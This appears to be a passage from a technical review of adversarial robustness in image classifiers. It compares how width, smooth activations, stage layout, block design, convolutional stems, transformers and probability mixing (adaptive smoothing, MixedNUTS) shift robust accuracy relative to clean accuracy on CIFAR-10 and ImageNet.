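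Wu and colleagues report a stronger effect, with stability falling as width increases throughout. They measure stability as the share of all test images whose predicted label survives the attack, including images that the network gets wrong. For TRADES, this share falls from 69.3% at width 1 to 68.3% at width 5 and 67.3% at width 10. Robust accuracy at width 1 is 47.8%, so the other 21.5 points come from answers that are wrong both before and after the attack. The attack pushes the network away from the true label, so it tends to leave wrong answers unchanged, and a less accurate network therefore scores higher. Among correctly classified images, stability under TRADES rises between widths 1 and 5 and falls slightly between 5 and 10.

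Their explanation concerns local smoothness, meaning how quickly the loss can change near an image. If L is the steepest slope of the loss anywhere within the budget ε, an attack can raise the loss by at most ε × L. For a simplified, fully connected network with m units per layer and H layers, they proved that, in the l2 norm,

$$L = O\big(\sqrt{mH}\big)$$

so the limit on the slope grows with the square root of the width. Doubling the width allows a slope about 1.4 times as steep. The proof assumes that training leaves the weights close to their random starting values, and an upper limit does not show that the actual slope grows. To check this, they recorded the steepest slope that the training attack encountered in WideResNets, and it was generally larger in the wider ones.

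A steeper loss does not necessarily make an answer easier to flip, because a wider network may also separate the right class from the others by a larger margin, which the attacker must overcome. This may be why stability under TRADES rose between widths 1 and 5 even though the measured slopes grew.

Other theory suggests that robust networks need more weights, not fewer. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) summarise results in which a network needs more weights to fit the data as the limit on its slope is lowered, which makes the function smoother. The two ideas are compatible because a large network may be able to represent a smoother function than a small one, but training does not necessarily find it.

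As a remedy, Wu and colleagues propose a stronger penalty on wider networks. Designers usually chose the penalty weight on a small network and reused it on a large one. Wu and colleagues tried six weights from 6 to 21 at each width. Robust accuracy peaked at 48.01% with a weight of 9 for width 1, at 55.61% with a weight of 12 for width 5, and at 56.43% with a weight of 18 for width 10.

For the widest network, raising the weight from 6 to 18 increased robust accuracy by 2.25 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.69 points, so part of the improvement came from trading one for the other. But width does help once the weight is set well. At a clean accuracy of about 82.2%, the network of width 10 has 56.4% robust accuracy, about one point more than the 55.5% obtained by interpolating between two settings at width 5, and it has four times as many parameters.

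Trying six weights on a wide network is expensive, so they automated the choice. Their method, Width Adjusted Regularization, first finds a good penalty weight on a thin network and records the ratio ζ between the ordinary loss and the additional loss caused by the attack. While training a wide network, it updates the weight λ after each batch:

$$\lambda_t = \max\!\left(\lambda_{t-1} + 0.1\left(\zeta - \frac{L_{\text{ordinary}}}{L_{\text{additional}}}\right),\; 0\right)$$

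The method raises the weight if the additional loss is too large for the target ratio. For the network of width 10, it produced a weight of 16.43 and reached 56.46% robust accuracy. This took 50 hours of processor time, including tuning the thin network, compared with 192 hours for the manual search.

Under AutoAttack, the resulting WideResNet-34-10 had 54.73% robust accuracy, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES model. With additional unlabelled photographs, a WideResNet-28-10 reached 60.02%, and doubling its width raised this to 61.84%. Without the extra data, doubling the width added only 0.8 points, measured under a weaker attack. The larger gain with more data is consistent with the idea that wide networks need more images to become robust, though the two comparisons also differ in depth and starting width.

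## Network designs that are more robust than their clean accuracy predicts

Some network designs have higher robust accuracy than others with the same clean accuracy, usually by one to three points when the training is well matched. Most design changes produce smaller gains. Under natural shifts, Taori and colleagues found that a new architecture hardly ever moved a model off the line relating clean accuracy to accuracy under shift. Wu, Liu and colleagues adversarially trained thousands of small networks with one recipe and found that clean accuracy predicted the robustness ranking almost perfectly, though less well among the best networks.

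### What a fair test requires

A fair test changes only the design, so both networks should be the same size, be trained on the same images with the same recipe, and be tested with the same attack.

Size can mean the number of weights or the amount of computation, and networks that are similar in one can differ in the other. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) compares a redesigned WideResNet, WRN-34-R, with the ordinary WRN-34-12. The two have almost the same number of weights, 68.1 million and 66.5 million, but WRN-34-R needs twice as much computation per image.

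A training recipe that suits one network design can work badly for another. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, trained 24 ImageNet networks with a fast form of adversarial training. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers, reached only 21.35% clean accuracy. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained the same network with a recipe adapted to it and reached 72.40%.

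The training recipe can also matter more than the network design. Singh and colleagues first trained ConvNeXt-T from random weights for 50 passes through the data, with light augmentation (random changes to the training images), and it reached 64.0% clean and 37.1% robust accuracy. They then kept the same design but started from an ordinarily trained network, used heavy augmentation and trained for 300 passes. Clean accuracy rose by 8.4 points and robust accuracy by 11.5.

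Comparing a new design with a poorly trained baseline exaggerates the design's advantage. With standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, Peng and colleagues measured 85.44% clean and 48.45% robust accuracy for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, and 85.52% and 51.96% for their redesigned version. The redesigned network had 3.5 points more robust accuracy and almost the same clean accuracy. Wang, Ye and colleagues got 87.49% and 50.96% from the ordinary network with their own schedule for standard adversarial training. Compared with that baseline, the redesigned network has only 1.0 point more robust accuracy and 2.0 points less clean accuracy.

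A design that raises both accuracies may only have moved along the trend line. If the line has slope b, and a design change adds ΔC to clean accuracy and ΔR to robust accuracy, then the change in effective robustness is

$$\Delta\rho = \Delta R - b\,\Delta C$$

With a slope of b = 1.3, a design that adds 2 points of clean accuracy has to add more than 2.6 points of robust accuracy to rise above the line. The slope varies from about 0.8 to 1.5 in the matched collections below, so the safest comparisons are between networks with nearly equal clean accuracy, where b hardly matters.

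### Smooth activation functions

Most convolutional networks use the ReLU activation function, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) argued that this jump weakens adversarial training, which uses gradients both to find the harmful change to the input and to update the weights. They tried smooth replacements such as SiLU, which multiplies x by 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), so its slope changes gradually near zero.

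They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a one-step attack at 4/255 and tested it with 200 steps of PGD. In rows two to four of the table, the network still used ReLU to compute its outputs, but gradients were computed with the slope of a smooth function instead of ReLU's.

| Change to the ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ReLU) | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Smooth gradients for the training attack | 68.3% | 34.5% |
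| Smooth gradients for the weight updates | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Smooth gradients for both | 68.9% | 36.9% |
| SmoothReLU throughout | 69.4% | 40.3% |
| SiLU throughout | 69.7% | 42.3% |

Smooth gradients made the training attack stronger, which raised robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. They also improved the weight updates, which raised both accuracies. Using a smooth function in the forward pass as well as the backward pass helped much more than smoothing the gradients alone.

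SmoothReLU returns zero for every negative input, just as ReLU does, so its gain cannot come from how it treats negative values. Xie and colleagues also tested ELU, which is smooth only when its parameter is 1. Robust accuracy fell from 41.1% at that setting to 33.2% when the parameter was 2. With a version that is smooth at every setting, robust accuracy never fell by more than 0.5 points.

Replacing ReLU with SiLU raised robust accuracy by 9.3 points and clean accuracy by 0.9 points. At the slopes seen on ImageNet, that clean gain would predict about one point of extra robust accuracy, so the robust gain was roughly eight points larger than predicted. Training the ReLU network for twice as long instead raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points and lowered robust accuracy by 1.8 points. A ReLU network three times as deep had 39.4% robust accuracy, still less than the small network with SiLU.

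EfficientNet-L1, a much larger network, reached 82.2% clean and 58.6% robust accuracy with SiLU. Its clean accuracy was 1.9 points below that of the same network after ordinary training, while the gap for the ResNet-50 was 7.1 points.

Later tests found smaller gains. Peng and colleagues replaced ReLU with SiLU in an ImageNet ResNet-50, which raised clean accuracy by 2.1 points and robust accuracy by 3.5. On CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues themselves found that SiLU made a ResNet-18 worse, even on its training images, although three other smooth functions helped. Huang and colleagues found that ReLU matched or beat smooth functions in most of their tests with a basic recipe, but SiLU was better with longer training and averaged weights.

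They traced part of the disagreement to weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training. Smooth activation functions worked properly only when training excluded the scale and shift values of the normalisation layers from weight decay. Smooth functions can therefore raise a network's robust accuracy well above what its clean accuracy predicts, but how far depends on the training recipe.

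### Where to put the depth and width

A residual network consists of blocks that each add their output to their input. The blocks form stages, and each new stage usually halves the height and width of the image representation and increases the number of channels. WideResNets have three stages, and the usual versions give every stage the same depth and the same width multiplier.

*Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) tested other ways of distributing width and depth across the stages of WideResNet-34-10, using standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Narrowing either of the first two stages made the network less robust, but narrowing the last stage could make it more robust, as long as enough channels remained to learn the task. Removing blocks from the last stage had a similar effect, but narrowing that stage gave the same gain with fewer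 weights.

Peng and colleagues propose a lower Lipschitz constant, meaning a smoother network, as the mechanism. This fits the earlier finding by Wu, Chen and colleagues that wider networks had steeper losses near the training images. It would also explain why adding width everywhere, as the usual WideResNets do, brings so little robustness.

This work produced the redesigned WRN-34-R. Huang and colleagues trained it with TRADES and measured 85.80% clean accuracy and 53.23% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 84.93% and 51.97% for WRN-34-12. The gains of 0.9 points in clean accuracy and 1.3 points in robust accuracy are about what the usual trend between the two would predict, and the new network uses twice the computation.

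Huang and colleagues then searched more systematically by adversarially training networks with all 343 combinations of 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9 or 11 blocks in each of three stages, and 512 more with eight possible widths per stage. Adding blocks or channels did not reliably raise robustness, but networks with similar computation differed a lot in robustness depending on where the blocks and channels were. The most robust networks had about half as many blocks in the last stage as in each of the others, and their widths followed a ratio of roughly 2 : 2.5 : 1. For the same computation, deep and narrow networks were more robust than shallow and wide ones, until extra depth began to reduce robustness.

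Peng and colleagues extended the rule to networks with any number of stages. For a network with n stages, they average the ratio of width W to depth D over all stages but the last:

$$\left(\frac{W_1}{D_1} + \frac{W_2}{D_2} + \dots + \frac{W_{n-1}}{D_{n-1}}\right) \Big/ (n-1)$$

Here W is the number of channels and D the number of blocks. On ImageNet, the most robust of the randomly chosen networks had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5, compared with 32 for an ordinary ResNet-50. The proposed replacement for ResNet-50 has 5, 8 and 13 blocks in its first three stages, with 36, 72 and 140 channels, and a single block in the last stage, which gives it a ratio of about 9. Clean accuracy also fell as the ratio rose, so part of the robustness gain at lower ratios comes from better classification overall.

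### The residual block

Huang and colleagues also redesigned the block. The WideResNet's basic block has two 3 × 3 convolutions, each of which combines values from a 3 × 3 neighbourhood. They replaced it with a bottleneck block, which reduces the number of channels, applies one 3 × 3 convolution and then restores the channels. They split that convolution into parallel groups and passed each group's output to the next. Finally, they added a modified squeeze-and-excitation module, which averages each channel over the whole image and uses the averages to strengthen some channels and weaken others.

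The table shows the effect of each step on a very large CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES. The number of weights stayed between 262 and 270 million, and the computation changed by less than 2%. The 40-step attack works on the gap between the network's scores.

| Block | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 85.51% | 54.52% |
| Bottleneck | 85.47% | 55.07% |
| + parallel groups | 85.47% | 55.53% |
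| + groups linked in sequence | 86.29% | 56.94% |
| + modified squeeze-and-excitation | 86.55% | 57.78% |

The bottleneck and the parallel groups together raised robust accuracy by 1.0 point and barely changed clean accuracy. The complete block added 3.3 points of robust accuracy and 1.0 point of clean accuracy. Huang and colleagues found these changes by experiment and have no theory of why they help.

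They combined the block with their rule for depth and width in a family of networks called RobustResNet. Every network in the comparison below received the same basic TRADES training and was attacked with AutoAttack, and the accuracies are averages over three runs. Each row pairs a special design with an ordinary or earlier network of nearly equal clean accuracy. Automatic searches for robust architectures produced RobNet and AdvRush.

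| Design | Weights | C / R | Compared with | Weights | C / R | Difference in R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobNet-large-v2 | 33M | 84.57 / 47.48 | WRN-28-10 | 37M | 84.62 / 51.66 | −4.2 |
| AdvRush | 33M | 84.95 / 52.90 | WRN-34-12 | 67M | 84.93 / 51.97 | +0.9 |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19M | 85.46 / 54.42 | WRN-70-16 | 267M | 85.51 / 52.80 | +1.6 |
| RobustResNet-A2 | 39M | 85.80 / 55.49 | WRN-34-R | 68M | 85.80 / 53.23 | +2.3 |

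This is the best evidence on CIFAR-10 that design can separate robust accuracy from clean accuracy. The clean accuracies differ by at most 0.05 points, so the slope of the line barely affects the comparison. The networks in the two RobustResNet rows are also smaller than the ones they beat. RobNet, however, falls well below the line, even though its designers were searching for robustness.

RobustResNets had higher clean and robust accuracy than WideResNets that used the same amount of computation. RobustResNet-A4 had 87.10% clean and 56.29% robust accuracy, 1.6 and 3.5 points more than WRN-70-16. Across the four ordinary WideResNets in the same comparison, robust accuracy rises about 1.4 points for each point of clean accuracy, so the higher clean accuracy would predict roughly 2.2 of the 3.5 points. This rate is uncertain because the four networks' clean accuracies span less than one point.

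Studies disagree about the squeeze-and-excitation module. Huang and colleagues found that the standard form lowered both clean and robust accuracy, and added a connection that lets the original values bypass the module. Peng and colleagues found that the standard form raised both, and suggested that Huang and colleagues had made the module's internal layer too small, with a sixteenth as many units as the network has channels. But in Peng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, a module with that same ratio still raised clean accuracy by 1.2 points and robust accuracy by 0.5, so the ratio cannot fully explain the disagreement. The two groups also used different networks.

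### How far above the line on ImageNet?

Most of this research used CIFAR-10, although RobustART, a 2021 benchmark, compared architectures and training techniques on versions of ImageNet. Peng and colleagues combined the main ideas into one set of changes for three ImageNet networks. They redistributed depth and width, made the first layers shrink the image more gradually, added squeeze-and-excitation modules and replaced ReLU with SiLU. They mark the redesigned networks with "Ra", for robust architecture. RobArch-S, one of their similar earlier networks, has about as many weights as a ResNet-50 but needs 1.5 times the computation. It has 70.58% clean and 44.12% robust accuracy in the comparison by Singh and colleagues.

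With standard adversarial training at 4/255, the gains under AutoAttack were much larger than on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Ordinary, C / R | Redesigned, C / R | Change in C | Change in R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.87 / 34.96 | 70.17 / 44.14 | +6.3 | +9.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 67.06 / 39.78 | 71.88 / 46.26 | +4.8 | +6.5 |
| WRN-101-2 | 69.30 / 42.00 | 73.44 / 48.94 | +4.1 | +6.9 |

Clean accuracy also rose by several points, so the gains in robust accuracy should be compared with the trend across ordinary networks. That trend can be fitted from the 24 networks that Peng and colleagues trained with the fast recipe, after excluding seven. Two of the runs failed, the recipe clearly did not suit ConvNeXt-T or Swin-T (a small transformer), and three are the redesigned networks. Across the remaining 17, all ordinary convolutional networks, clean accuracy (C) and accuracy under ten steps of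 PGD (R) have a correlation of 0.98, and the fitted line is R = 0.775 × C − 11.1, in percent.

| Network | Weights | C | R | Distance from line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra WRN-101-2 | 104M | 66.08 | 43.81 | +3.7 |
| Ra ResNet-101 | 46M | 64.40 | 42.06 | +3.3 |
| Ra ResNet-50 | 26M | 62.02 | 39.65 | +2.7 |
| RegNetY-8GF | 39M | 63.61 | 40.15 | +2.0 |
| RegNetX-8GF | 40M | 60.26 | 36.89 | +1.3 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 30M | 55.90 | 33.26 | +1.1 |
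| ResNet-101 | 45M | 58.04 | 33.90 | 0.0 |
| WRN-101-2 | 127M | 61.63 | 36.23 | −0.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 60M | 61.55 | 35.85 | −0.7 |
| WRN-50-2 | 69M | 60.66 | 34.10 | −1.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 26M | 56.09 | 30.43 | −1.9 |

The other nine fitted networks lie within 0.8 points of the line. The standard deviation around it is 1.0 point, so the redesigned networks stand out. They are still 2.5 to 2.8 points above the line on logit axes. Two of them have higher clean accuracy than any fitted network, so their distances from the line depend on extending it slightly past the fitted data.

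With this recipe, the redesigned ResNet-50 gained 9.2 points of robust accuracy over the ordinary one. The line predicts about half of that gain from its higher clean accuracy, and the rest is a rise in effective robustness. The same calculation, using the slope of 0.775, works for each step of the redesign, though the order of the steps may affect how much each one adds.

| Step | Change in C | Change in R | Change relative to line |
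|---|---|---|---|
| Depth and width | +1.80 | +3.28 | +1.9 |
| More gradual first layers | +0.15 | +1.03 | +0.9 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | +2.22 | +1.53 | −0.2 |
| SiLU | +1.80 | +3.22 | +1.8 |

Squeeze-and-excitation therefore raised robust accuracy about as much as its gain in clean accuracy predicts. Redistributing the network's depth and width and smoothing its activation function raised robust accuracy by about twice as much as the clean gain predicts.

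The result is less clear for the fully trained networks under AutoAttack. A line fitted to the three ordinary networks rises 1.3 points in robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy, and the three redesigned networks lie only 0.6 to 1.3 points above it. Three networks make a poor baseline, and the line has to be extrapolated because the redesigned networks all have higher clean accuracy than the ordinary ones. Comparing two networks directly avoids most of this problem. The redesigned ResNet-50 has a fifth as many weights as the ordinary WRN-101-2, yet its clean accuracy is 0.9 points higher and its robust accuracy is 2.1 points higher. At a slope of 1.3, the gain in clean accuracy accounts for all but about one point of the gain in robust accuracy.

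ImageNet seems to leave more room for better designs, but mostly for designs that raise clean and robust accuracy together. The usual ImageNet baselines are also old. ResNet-50 dates from 2015, and later research on ordinary training had already produced designs with higher clean accuracy. RegNetY-8GF, which was not designed for robustness, comes close to the redesigned networks in both clean and robust accuracy.

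### Smaller gains with better training

On CIFAR-10, the same redesign had very little effect on the largest network with the most training data. The table shows WideResNet-70-16 under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Training | Ordinary, C / R | Redesigned, C / R | Change in C | Change in R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no additional images | 86.26 / 50.19 | 86.72 / 52.13 | +0.46 | +1.94 |
| 1 million synthetic images | 91.82 / 65.02 | 92.16 / 66.33 | +0.34 | +1.31 |
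| 50 million synthetic images | 93.25 / 70.69 | 93.27 / 71.07 | +0.02 | +0.38 |

The two networks in the last row have almost identical clean accuracy, so clean accuracy does not predict the 0.38-point gain in robust accuracy. The gain is 38 of the 10,000 test images, too few to rule out chance differences between training runs. The ordinary network's scores are those of the leaderboard model by Wang, Pang and colleagues, so the two networks also come from different laboratories.

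RobustResNet's advantage also shrinks with a stronger training recipe. With the basic recipe, RobustResNet-A4's robust accuracy was 3.5 points higher than WRN-70-16's. With longer training, averaged weights and stronger augmentation, it reached 61.10%, only 1.0 point above the best published WRN-70-16 trained without additional images.

The advantage of a better design does not always shrink with more data. For the redesigned WideResNet-28-10, Peng and colleagues measured gains of 3.5 points without additional images and 3.4 with a million synthetic ones. However, they found gains of only 0.3 points with TRADES and 0.5 with MART, below the 1 to 3 points they report in their summary. If better designs help mainly because they learn more from limited data, their advantage should shrink as the data grow. The WideResNet-70-16 results fit that explanation, but there are too few matched runs with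 large datasets to confirm it.

### Convolutional stems

The first layers of a network, called the stem, shrink the image before the main blocks process it. A vision transformer usually cuts the image into non-overlapping squares of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each one into a list of numbers. ConvNeXt does the same with 4 × 4 squares. A convolutional stem instead shrinks the image in several smaller steps with overlapping windows.

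Peng and colleagues tested this overlap on a ResNet-50. With non-overlapping 4 × 4 windows, the network had 55.40% clean and 31.68% robust accuracy. Moving the window one pixel at a time, so that neighbouring windows overlapped, raised these to 56.72% and 33.20%.

Singh and colleagues tested convolutional stems on ConvNeXts, vision transformers (ViTs) and an intermediate design, the isotropic ConvNeXt, which cuts up the image like a transformer but then uses convolutions. The stem adds at most 8% to the computation. They trained seven networks with and without it, using the same basic recipe of ordinary pre-training, heavy augmentation and 50 passes of adversarial training. A line fitted to these 14 networks has a slope of 1.47 and a correlation of 0.96. The last column gives the change in distance from that line.

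| Network | Without stem, C / R | With stem, C / R | Change relative to line |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 71.0 / 46.5 | 69.1 / 47.5 | +3.8 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 64.5 / 38.5 | 69.5 / 42.1 | −3.7 |
| ViT-S | 65.2 / 39.2 | 69.9 / 44.0 | −2.1 |
| ViT-M | 71.7 / 47.2 | 72.4 / 48.8 | +0.6 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 74.1 / 52.3 | 74.1 / 52.4 | +0.1 |
| ViT-B | 73.3 / 50.0 | 74.4 / 52.6 | +1.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 75.6 / 54.3 | 75.3 / 54.4 | +0.5 |

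The average change relative to the line is almost zero. The three small networks show large changes in both directions, but after 300 passes these shrink to +0.5, −0.1 and −0.7 points. Against the attack used in training, the stem therefore moves a network along the line. It helps the vision transformers considerably and the larger ConvNeXts hardly at all.

The stem has a much larger effect on robustness to attacks not used in training. Singh and colleagues trained only against l-infinity attacks but also tested against l2 attacks with a budget of 2. After 300 epochs of training, adding the stem to ConvNeXt-T raised accuracy under the l2 attack from 38.02% to 48.42%, while clean accuracy rose only from 72.40% to 72.72% and accuracy under the l-infinity attack from 48.60% to 49.46%. Whether a design is more robust than its clean accuracy predicts can therefore depend on the threat model. Smaller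 windows in the first layer helped most against the l2 attack, but Singh and colleagues do not know why.

### Transformers and convolutional networks

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, trained transformers and convolutional networks in the same way and found that transformers were no more robust to attacks. Transformers did do better on natural shifts, which the researchers credited to the self-attention layers that let each part of the image draw on every other part. Early comparisons had suggested that transformers were more robust, but they often gave the transformers more data or a more modern training recipe.

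In tests by Singh and colleagues, the two small ImageNet networks from Bai's group have similar clean and robust accuracy. The ResNet-50 has 67.44% clean and 35.54% robust accuracy, and the transformer has 66.62% and 36.56%. The one-point difference in robust accuracy is close to the sampling error for 5,000 test images. But under the l2 attack, which neither network was trained on, the transformer has 41.40% robust accuracy and the ResNet-50 has only 18.16%.

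Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, argued that robustness depends on both the choice of transformer and the training recipe. They used XCiT, a transformer whose attention compares channels instead of image patches, and trained it with light augmentation, strong weight decay and an attack budget that rises gradually at the start of training. XCiT-S12 reached 72.34% clean and 41.78% robust accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 66.78% and 37.88% for a standard small transformer from the same group.

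That gain is mostly in clean accuracy. The same group's ConvNeXt-T had 71.60% clean and 44.40% robust accuracy, so the convolutional network was 2.6 points more robust with 0.7 points less clean accuracy. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that XCiT and ConvNeXt do better than ResNet because the one-step training attack stays effective on them throughout training. If so, part of a design's advantage comes from how well it works with that attack, and training with a stronger one might reduce the advantage.

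The longest runs by Singh and colleagues allow a closer comparison of the two kinds of network. The four networks below all have convolutional stems and were trained for 250 or 300 passes with a two-step attack.

| Network | Weights | Clean | l-infinity, 4/255 | l2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 23M | 72.56% | 48.08% | 50.40% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 29M | 72.72% | 49.46% | 48.42% |
| ViT-B | 87M | 76.30% | 54.66% | 56.30% |
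| ConvNeXt-B | 89M | 75.90% | 56.14% | 49.12% |

At nearly equal clean accuracy, the convolutional networks are about 1.5 points more robust to the attack used in training, and the transformers are 2 to 7 points more robust to the l2 attack. Singh and colleagues conclude that neither design is clearly better. Another group also trained a Swin-B transformer and a ConvNeXt-B alike, and the two differed by only 0.3 points under the l-infinity attack. Bai and colleagues' conclusion about attacks therefore still holds for the l-infinity budget, though convolutions perhaps have a slight advantage.

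On CIFAR-10, transformers look much worse. XCiT-L12 has 91.73% clean accuracy and 57.58% robust accuracy. The redesigned WideResNet-34-12, which has two-thirds as many weights and was trained with a million synthetic images, has 91.75% and 65.71%. The line fitted earlier to leaderboard WideResNets predicts about 64% robust accuracy at this clean accuracy, so XCiT-L12 is 6.6 points below the line.

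Differences in training are a more likely explanation for most of the gap than self-attention. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned their ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem, already robust on ImageNet, on CIFAR-10. This convolutional network reached 93.55% clean and 58.17% robust accuracy, 8.5 points below the same line and even further below it than XCiT-L12. The strong WideResNets, by contrast, trained on large numbers of synthetic CIFAR-10 images.

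## Combining a robust and an ordinary classifier, and gains that stronger attacks remove

A trained robust network can move relative to the trend line without further adversarial training. Combining it with an ordinary network raises clean accuracy. Adding a component that makes the usual attacks fail raises measured robust accuracy, whether or not altered inputs that fool it still exist.

### Averaging two classifiers' probabilities

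A classifier normally turns its scores into a probability for each class and answers with the most probable one. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, average the probabilities of an ordinary network g and a robust network h:

$$p_i(x) = (1-\alpha)\,g_i(x) + \alpha\,h_i(x)$$

Here i is the class and α is the weight on the robust network. Neither network needs retraining, and the user can change α at any time.

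An attacker can usually make g almost certain of a wrong class. In the worst case, g gives that class a probability of 1 and the right class 0, which puts the right class behind by 1 − α. If h prefers the right class by a margin m, it contributes a lead of αm. The mixture therefore keeps the right answer whenever

$$m \ge \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

Since m cannot exceed 1, α must be at least 1/2. The argument assumes nothing about g. It would fail for a mixture of raw scores, which have no upper limit, because an attacker could make g's scores large enough to outweigh h's.

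Suppose there are only two classes, cat and dog, and α is 0.6. If g assigns a probability of 1 to one class, h needs a margin of about 0.67 to change the combined prediction. Every image in the table shows a cat, and the probabilities are invented.

| Image | Ordinary network, cat | Robust network, cat | Mixture, cat | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, robust network unsure and wrong | 98% | 35% | 60.2% | cat |
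| Clean, robust network confident and wrong | 98% | 10% | 45.2% | dog |
| Attacked, robust network confident and right | 1% | 90% | 54.4% | cat |
| Attacked, robust network less confident but right | 1% | 75% | 45.4% | dog |

Raising α to 0.8 would make the mixture classify the last row correctly, with "cat" at 60.2%, but misclassify the first row, where "cat" would drop to 47.6%.

Mixing therefore helps only if the robust network is more confident when it is right under attack than when it is wrong on clean images. Bai, Anderson and colleagues measured the confidence of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 as the gap between its top two probabilities. The gap averaged 0.77 on images it classified correctly under AutoAttack and 0.43 on clean images it got wrong, with medians of 0.93 and 0.38. An ordinary ResNet-18 had an average gap of 0.98 when it was right on clean images and 0.99 when it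 misclassified images under AutoAttack, so its confidence does not indicate when it is right.

They also mixed two WideResNet-34-10 networks, one trained ordinarily and one trained with TRADES. At one setting, the mixture had about 92.5% clean accuracy and 50% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. A single TRADES network of the same design, with a penalty weight of 1, had about the same robust accuracy but only 88.64% clean accuracy. However, the mixture is larger because it runs two networks.

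### A separate weight for each image

Adaptive smoothing replaces the fixed α with a mixing network that chooses α for each image. This network, a modified ResNet-18, takes intermediate values from both classifiers as input. It works much like an attack detector, and should give a low α for clean images and a high α for attacked ones. Bai, Anderson and colleagues trained it on both kinds of image and left the two classifiers unchanged.

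They proved that an ideal choice of α exists, which makes the mixture right whenever either classifier is right. But the proof uses the true label to pick the classifier, so it does not show that a network could learn to make that choice.

The mixing network also gives the attacker a new target, because lowering α gives the vulnerable network more weight. Earlier researchers had almost completely defeated a similar detector by attacking it and the classifier together. Bai, Anderson and colleagues therefore trained the mixing network on attacks designed to lower α as well, and added such an attack to AutoAttack for testing. They found that the system resists the kinds of attack used in its training, but this doesn't show how it would perform against a very different one. However, they cite another group's finding that the mixture was more robust than its robust network alone when the threat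 model changed between training and testing.

### The transformation in MixedNUTS

Yatong Bai, who led the work on adaptive smoothing, also led *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which returns to a fixed α and instead changes the two networks' confidence. *MixedNUTS* discards the ordinary network's confidence by giving its chosen class a probability of 1 and every other class 0.

For the robust network, they first standardise the scores of each image to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each standardised score z then becomes

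$$s\cdot \mathrm{sign}(u)\,|u|^{p}, \qquad u = \mathrm{GELU}(z + c)$$

GELU is a smooth function that moves most negative values close to zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. The power p then shrinks small values and enlarges large ones. For CIFAR-10, the settings were c = −1.1, p = 4 and s = 5, with α = 0.999.

The next table applies these settings to three invented sets of ten scores. The margin is the gap between the top two probabilities.

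| Standardised scores | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|
| One class at 3, nine at −0.33 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Two classes at 2.01 and 1.99, eight at −0.5 | 0.008 | 0.043 |
| One class at 1.3, three at 1.2, six at −0.82 | 0.021 | 0.0001 |

With α at 0.999, a margin of only about 0.001 is enough for the robust network's prediction to override the ordinary network's. The robust network's prediction is used for the first two images, and the ordinary network's for the last, where four classes compete. The transformation has reversed the order of the last two margins. If it had kept all images in the same order, adjusting α alone would have worked just as well.

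These settings came from a search over 512 combinations of s, p and c, using 1,000 images. For each combination, the search set α so that 98.5% of the images the robust network classified correctly under attack stayed above the required margin. It then chose the combination with the fewest clean errors above that margin. The 98.5% target implies a robust accuracy of about 70.0% (0.985 × 71.07), close to the measured 69.71%.

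### Results and costs

Both systems use the same ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-152 with 98.50% clean and 0% robust accuracy. MixedNUTS uses the redesigned WideResNet-70-16 by Peng and colleagues as its robust network. Adaptive smoothing appears to use the 2023 model by Wang, Pang and colleagues, since RobustBench lists the same architecture and 50 million synthetic images for adaptive smoothing.

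The last column gives the distance from the line R = 1.34 × C − 58.7, fitted earlier to 16 WideResNet-28-10 models. Those models have clean accuracies of up to 93.7%, so the line is extended slightly beyond that range for the two mixtures.

| Classifier | Weights | Billion operations per image | C | R | S | Distance from line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267M | 78 | 93.25 | 70.69 | 75.8% | +4.5 |
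| Adaptive smoothing | 567M | 117 | 95.23 | 68.06 | 71.5% | −0.8 |
| Redesigned WideResNet-70-16 | 267M | 121 | 93.27 | 71.07 | 76.2% | +4.8 |
| MixedNUTS | 500M | 151 | 95.19 | 69.71 | 73.2% | +0.9 |

Each mixture gains almost two points of clean accuracy, but adaptive smoothing loses 2.6 points of robust accuracy and MixedNUTS loses 1.4. MixedNUTS makes 29% fewer errors than its robust network on clean images and 5% more under attack. On CIFAR-100, where making a model robust usually lowers clean accuracy more, MixedNUTS gains 7.9 points of clean accuracy and loses only 0.9 points of robust accuracy.

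Relative to the trend line, though, mixing lowers effective robustness by 3.9 points for MixedNUTS and 5.3 for adaptive smoothing. Mixing therefore trades robust accuracy for clean accuracy at a favourable rate, but it does not make a model more robust than its clean accuracy predicts. It may still suit someone who expects mostly clean images.

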